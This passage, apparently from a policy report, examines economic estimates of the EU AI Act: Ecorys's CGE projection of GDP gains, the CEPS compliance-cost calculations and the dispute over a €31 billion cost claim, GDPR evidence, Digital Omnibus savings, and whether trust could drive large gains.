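The mislabelled tables are a checking failure and do not discredit CGE models in general, which have a respectable record. Devarajan and Robinson describe a case from the early 1990s, when 13 African countries shared a currency tied to the French franc. By conventional estimates, it was only mildly overvalued. A simple CGE calculation that allowed for changes in the countries' import and export prices put the overvaluation at almost 50%, and in January 1994 the governments devalued by 50%. Economists could measure those price changes, whereas Ecorys had to rely on opinion for the size of its shocks and on a model for their effects.

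Critics of CGE models usually complain that outsiders cannot see why a model produces a given result. Burfisher (2017), in *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a textbook on these models, acknowledges that critics call them "black boxes" but answers that basic economics can explain their results. Charles Ballard, who builds such models, concedes that other researchers cannot easily replicate the output. Denniss and Saunders (2025), in *The limits of CGE modelling*, written for an Australian think tank, argue that people rarely discuss the assumptions that shape the results and too often use the models to persuade.

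Devarajan and Robinson recommend changing one input at a time to see which ones matter, and comparing the results with those of other models and methods. Ecorys did not publish a breakdown of each input's effect or a sensitivity test, which would show how much the total changes when an assumption changes. It also did not list the values it took from the literature for some of the model's coefficients.

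For a rough comparison, Cardona, Duch-Brown and colleagues (2015) also used a general equilibrium model in *The Macro-economic Impact of e-Commerce in the EU Digital Single Market*. They estimated that the shift from offline to online retail added 0.14% to EU GDP, with output falling by 2.6% in retail and rising in other sectors. Ecorys projected that ethical rules for AI would produce a gain more than 13 times as large, with no sector losing output. AI may well affect more of the economy than online shopping does, but the projection covers only the effect of the rules. A projected gain of that size needs stronger support than a single run of one model for each option.

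Parliament has sought outside scrutiny of such models before, asking the think tank CEPS to appraise the CGE model behind the Commission's impact assessment of a proposed trade agreement with the United States. A similar review of the Ecorys model could have begun with employment, because halving the 2.2% rise in jobs would, by the approximation above, cut the headline figure by roughly €90 billion to €100 billion.

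## What cost calculations, studies of existing rules and business surveys show

The Ecorys model has no separate input for what firms would spend to comply with ethical rules. Researchers have since estimated compliance costs for the AI Act, but not its benefits. Even their highest estimate is small compared with the projected gain, so including these costs would barely change the €294.9 billion figure. The projection depends on the size of the benefits, for which there is much less evidence than for the costs.

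### What it costs to comply with the Act

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) contains the main cost calculation. The Commission ordered the study from the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone to support its own assessment of the Act. Using a method from Germany's federal statistical office, the researchers listed the tasks that each legal requirement would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. They then added the cost of outside services and extra staff.

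The team applied this method to an imaginary AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, and to five requirements from the Commission's 2020 white paper.

| Requirement | Yearly cost for one system |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Provision of information | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

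The total is 17% of the system's development cost. Staff time makes up €10,977 of it, for about 343 hours at €32 an hour. Most of the experts at one of the team's workshops thought that wage was too low for AI specialists. Doubling it would raise the total by a little over a third.

To extend the estimate from one system to the whole EU, the team divided low and high forecasts of AI investment in 2025, €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion, by €170,000 per system. This gives between 186,000 and 390,000 systems.

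| EU cost in 2025 | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, full cost | €5.5 billion | €11.4 billion |
| Minus what firms would do anyway | €3.5 billion | €7.3 billion |
| High-risk systems only (10% of the total) | €347 million | €726 million |
| Plus certification of high-risk systems | not estimated | €1.5 billion |

The executive summary gives a range of €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion, which is easy to misread because it covers the whole world.

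The team had no data on how many firms already met the requirements, so it ranked industries by how heavily they use data. It assumed that the IT industry would avoid half the cost and that other industries would partly or fully catch up by 2025. These assumptions cut the total by 36%. The 10% share of high-risk systems is another assumption, and the cost rises in proportion to it. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew the real share. They also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants, because these vary widely between firms.

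The certification estimate has a firmer basis, since other products already go through similar checks. Renda and colleagues put the cost at €16,800 to €23,000 for each AI system. Earlier interviews with manufacturers had produced estimates of about €24,800 for a laptop and €25,200 to €31,000 for a lift. Some experts still expected testing to cost more for AI, at least in the first years, because there were no common test procedures.

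The Ecorys projection covers AI in general, so its closest match is the first row of the table, although the five requirements differ from the ethical framework. The upper figure in that row, €11.4 billion, is about a sixteenth of the €182 billion that Ecorys projected for uniform rules in 2025. It is also less than 0.1% of EU GDP.

Economists would not simply subtract this spending from GDP, since a firm's payment to an auditor is also the auditor's income. As a rough test, though, common rules would cover their direct costs if they raised GDP by about 0.1%. Evas's firmer conclusion, that either form of EU action is better than none, depends on a benefit of roughly that size, whereas the projected €294.9 billion gain is about 19 times as large.

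### The dispute over €31 billion

A much higher estimate drew more attention. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Benjamin Mueller was an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that had also criticised the GDPR. A press release from the think tank put the yearly cost at €10.9 billion by 2025.

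The CEPS researchers objected that Mueller had taken his numbers from their study and misused them. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they suggested that he had multiplied their 17% by the high forecast for all AI investment. That calculation would include systems that the Act's main duties do not cover and ignore what firms already do.

The tables in the original study support this explanation. The high estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion for all AI systems at full cost. For high-risk systems only, after the deduction for existing practice, the total is €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification.

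Mueller defended his figure by arguing that the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The Center had classified more than a third of the economy as high-risk by counting whole sectors such as education and health. CEPS replied that the proposal covered particular uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place.

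People can reasonably dispute what share of AI systems is high-risk, but that share cannot explain the €31 billion figure. If 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the CEPS tables would give about €11 billion over five years, even without the deduction for existing practice. The total would reach €31 billion only if nearly every AI system in Europe were high-risk.

The predicted fall in investment has a similar problem. A 17% cost on a tenth of all systems comes to less than 2% of total AI investment. Investment could fall by more if firms abandoned projects, but the CEPS study did not estimate how firms would respond.

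Mueller had a stronger case on small firms. He wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that needs a quality management system, which is documented procedures for controlling how a company develops its products. CEPS thought he had added its upper estimate for setting up such a system (€330,000) to the yearly upkeep (€71,400). Commission staff considered it misleading to include this cost, because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the claim was false.

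Yet in the study by Renda and colleagues, a specialist in health software at Philips estimated the cost at €80,000 to €160,000 for a company with 100 employees. That is well below €400,000 but still a lot of money for a small company. The researchers expected the expense to deter some newcomers from developing high-risk AI.

The Center also had a reason to think its total was too low. A summary of the report by ITIF (2021), the Center's parent organisation, lists effects that the calculation leaves out, including lost investment in start-ups and the departure of entrepreneurs to other countries. The CEPS figures leave these out too. They measure what firms would spend on compliance, which could be much less than the economy would lose if firms gave up useful projects.

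In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year. The CEPS study has the same figure as its upper estimate for the whole world, while its upper estimate for the EU is €726 million. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have mistaken the global figure for a European one.

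### What the GDPR did to firms

Predictions about the Act are easier to judge by comparison with a law that firms have already had to follow, such as the GDPR. Renda and colleagues collected several widely differing estimates of what the GDPR cost small and medium-sized firms. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18% had spent more. In a 2020 survey by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, 74% of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than $100,000. Before the GDPR existed, Christensen and colleagues had predicted that it would cost an average small or medium-sized firm about €3,000 to €7,200 a year.

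Some of this spread arises because the figures cover different firms and mix one-off preparation with yearly costs. Even so, it suggests that compliance estimates for the AI Act are imprecise. The surveys measure only what firms spent, so they can't be used to test Ecorys's claim that the GDPR had done the European economy no significant harm. That would require comparing firms under the law with similar firms outside it.

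Economists have made such comparisons, and some of their results contradict Ecorys. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in European technology firms fell relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that many apps left Google's app store and that developers launched fewer new ones.

Neither result measures the effect on GDP. Some of the lost apps may have had few users or handled personal data badly, and the GDPR applies to far more firms than the AI Act's high-risk rules do. But the findings give some support to the fear of economic harm, and compliance estimates omit this kind of loss.

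### The savings from simplifying the Act

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal to amend the Act, puts possible savings at €297.2 million to €433.2 million. A briefing by Niestadt (2026), also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* and published by the same research service as Evas's study, reports savings of up to €429.5 million a year. The small difference between the two upper figures appears to be money that public authorities would save.

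€222.75 million of the maximum, more than half, would come from ending firms' legal duty to make sure that their staff understand AI well enough. The Commission started with 1.65 million firms that have ten or more employees, took the 13.5% that used AI and assumed that the duty cost each of them €1,000. The €1,000 is a rough guess, so the €222.75 million is too. The 2021 cost estimates could not have included the duty because it was not in the Commission's original proposal.

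Another €68 million to €204 million would come from delaying the high-risk rules until technical standards are ready. The Commission assumed that compliance without standards would cost 34% more. It took this number from a survey of companies that had joined the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing for the Act. Of those that answered, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% by 50% to 80%, and about 27% by 20% to 50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure.

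The average comes to exactly 34% if the first group is counted as 80%, the next two at their midpoints and the companies that gave no figure as zero. Leaving those companies out raises the average to about 57%, which would put the savings between €113 million and €340 million. However, the survey received only 44 responses, and companies that want a delay have a reason to report high costs.

The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the proposal, on the grounds that the changes were technical. According to Niestadt, it acknowledged that several of its original compliance estimates might have been too low. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament approved an amended law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's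 final approval at the end of that month. The savings estimates are for the Commission's proposal, so they may not match the final law.

These estimates also omit the benefits of the rules. In 2021 the Commission expected the Act to increase trust in AI and therefore its use. In 2025 it accepted that a delay might slightly postpone these effects, but did not estimate their value in euros. In the Ecorys projection, coordinated rules add €32.6 billion to GDP in their first year alone, so postponing them would be very expensive. The Commission instead counted the delay as a saving of at most €204 million.

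### Whether common rules have brought legal certainty

Ecorys and Evas expected common rules to help firms by making the law clearer. Surveys taken while the AI Act was being introduced suggest that this has not happened yet. The most frequent complaint in the AI Pact survey, from 75% of respondents, was that the requirements were ambiguous and guidance was lacking. In autumn 2025, the European Commission consulted small and medium-sized firms on its digital rules and received 106 responses. The most common difficulty with the Act, cited by 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, while only 12% mentioned a lack of resources.

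Unclear rules were already a concern before the Commission proposed the Act. Renda and colleagues analysed 408 position papers on the 2020 white paper and found that at least 74 considered the definition of "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement, while at least 46 mentioned compliance costs. The organisations that wrote these papers seem to have worried about unclear rules at least as much as about compliance costs, though they do not represent all firms.

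This is only weak evidence against the projection. When the Commission ran its surveys, the high-risk rules had not yet taken effect and the standards were unfinished, so some confusion was likely. The Commission also did not ask firms whether they would have preferred 27 national laws, the comparison needed to judge the value of acting at EU level. But the surveys suggest that legal certainty takes longer to achieve than Ecorys assumed.

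### Whether trust could produce so large a gain

The largest benefit in the Ecorys argument is public trust, which the cost studies do not measure. A UK government evidence annex on AI governance criticises the CEPS study for this omission. It describes measuring compliance costs as an important first step, but notes that stopping there leaves out consumers' trust and uncertainty in the market.

Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Niestadt cites Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act sets "guardrails, not barriers" and could increase public trust and legal clarity. She also cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who find that some transparency requirements may affect innovation and ask for clearer legal definitions. Both views could be true of different parts of the law. Neither group estimates how much more AI people and firms would use because of the rules,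 which is the number Ecorys needed.

Even if the rules raise trust, they may not increase AI use much where something else holds firms back. A company without the skills to use AI will not adopt it just because its customers trust it. The rules could also raise trust among people who already use AI, which would add little to output.

Forecasts in the CEPS study put all AI investment in the EU in 2025 at between €31.7 billion and €66.3 billion. Ecorys projected that ethical rules alone would add €182 billion to €244.5 billion to GDP in the same year. The rules could account for only part of Europe's use of AI, and even at the low end of Ecorys's range, that part would have to produce nearly three times as much as the higher forecast for all AI investment. The comparison is only a rough check on the size of the gain, because investment and output are different measures and a cheap tool can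 save a firm far more than it costs.

Estimates of AI's total effect on productivity also give reason for caution. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity in the United States only modestly over ten years, although Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated much larger gains with a similar method. IMF economists applied Acemoglu's approach to Europe in 2025 and also found a modest gain. The gain was even smaller in a scenario where regulation limits the use of AI in some tasks and occupations.

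These estimates cover productivity over different periods and leave out employment, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.9% rise in GDP. A closer comparison is with the roughly 0.5 percentage points that productivity contributes to the Ecorys result. The IMF scenario shows how much depends on the starting assumption. IMF economists assumed that regulation would restrict the use of AI and found a loss, whereas Ecorys started from experts who mostly expected regulation to encourage it and found a gain.
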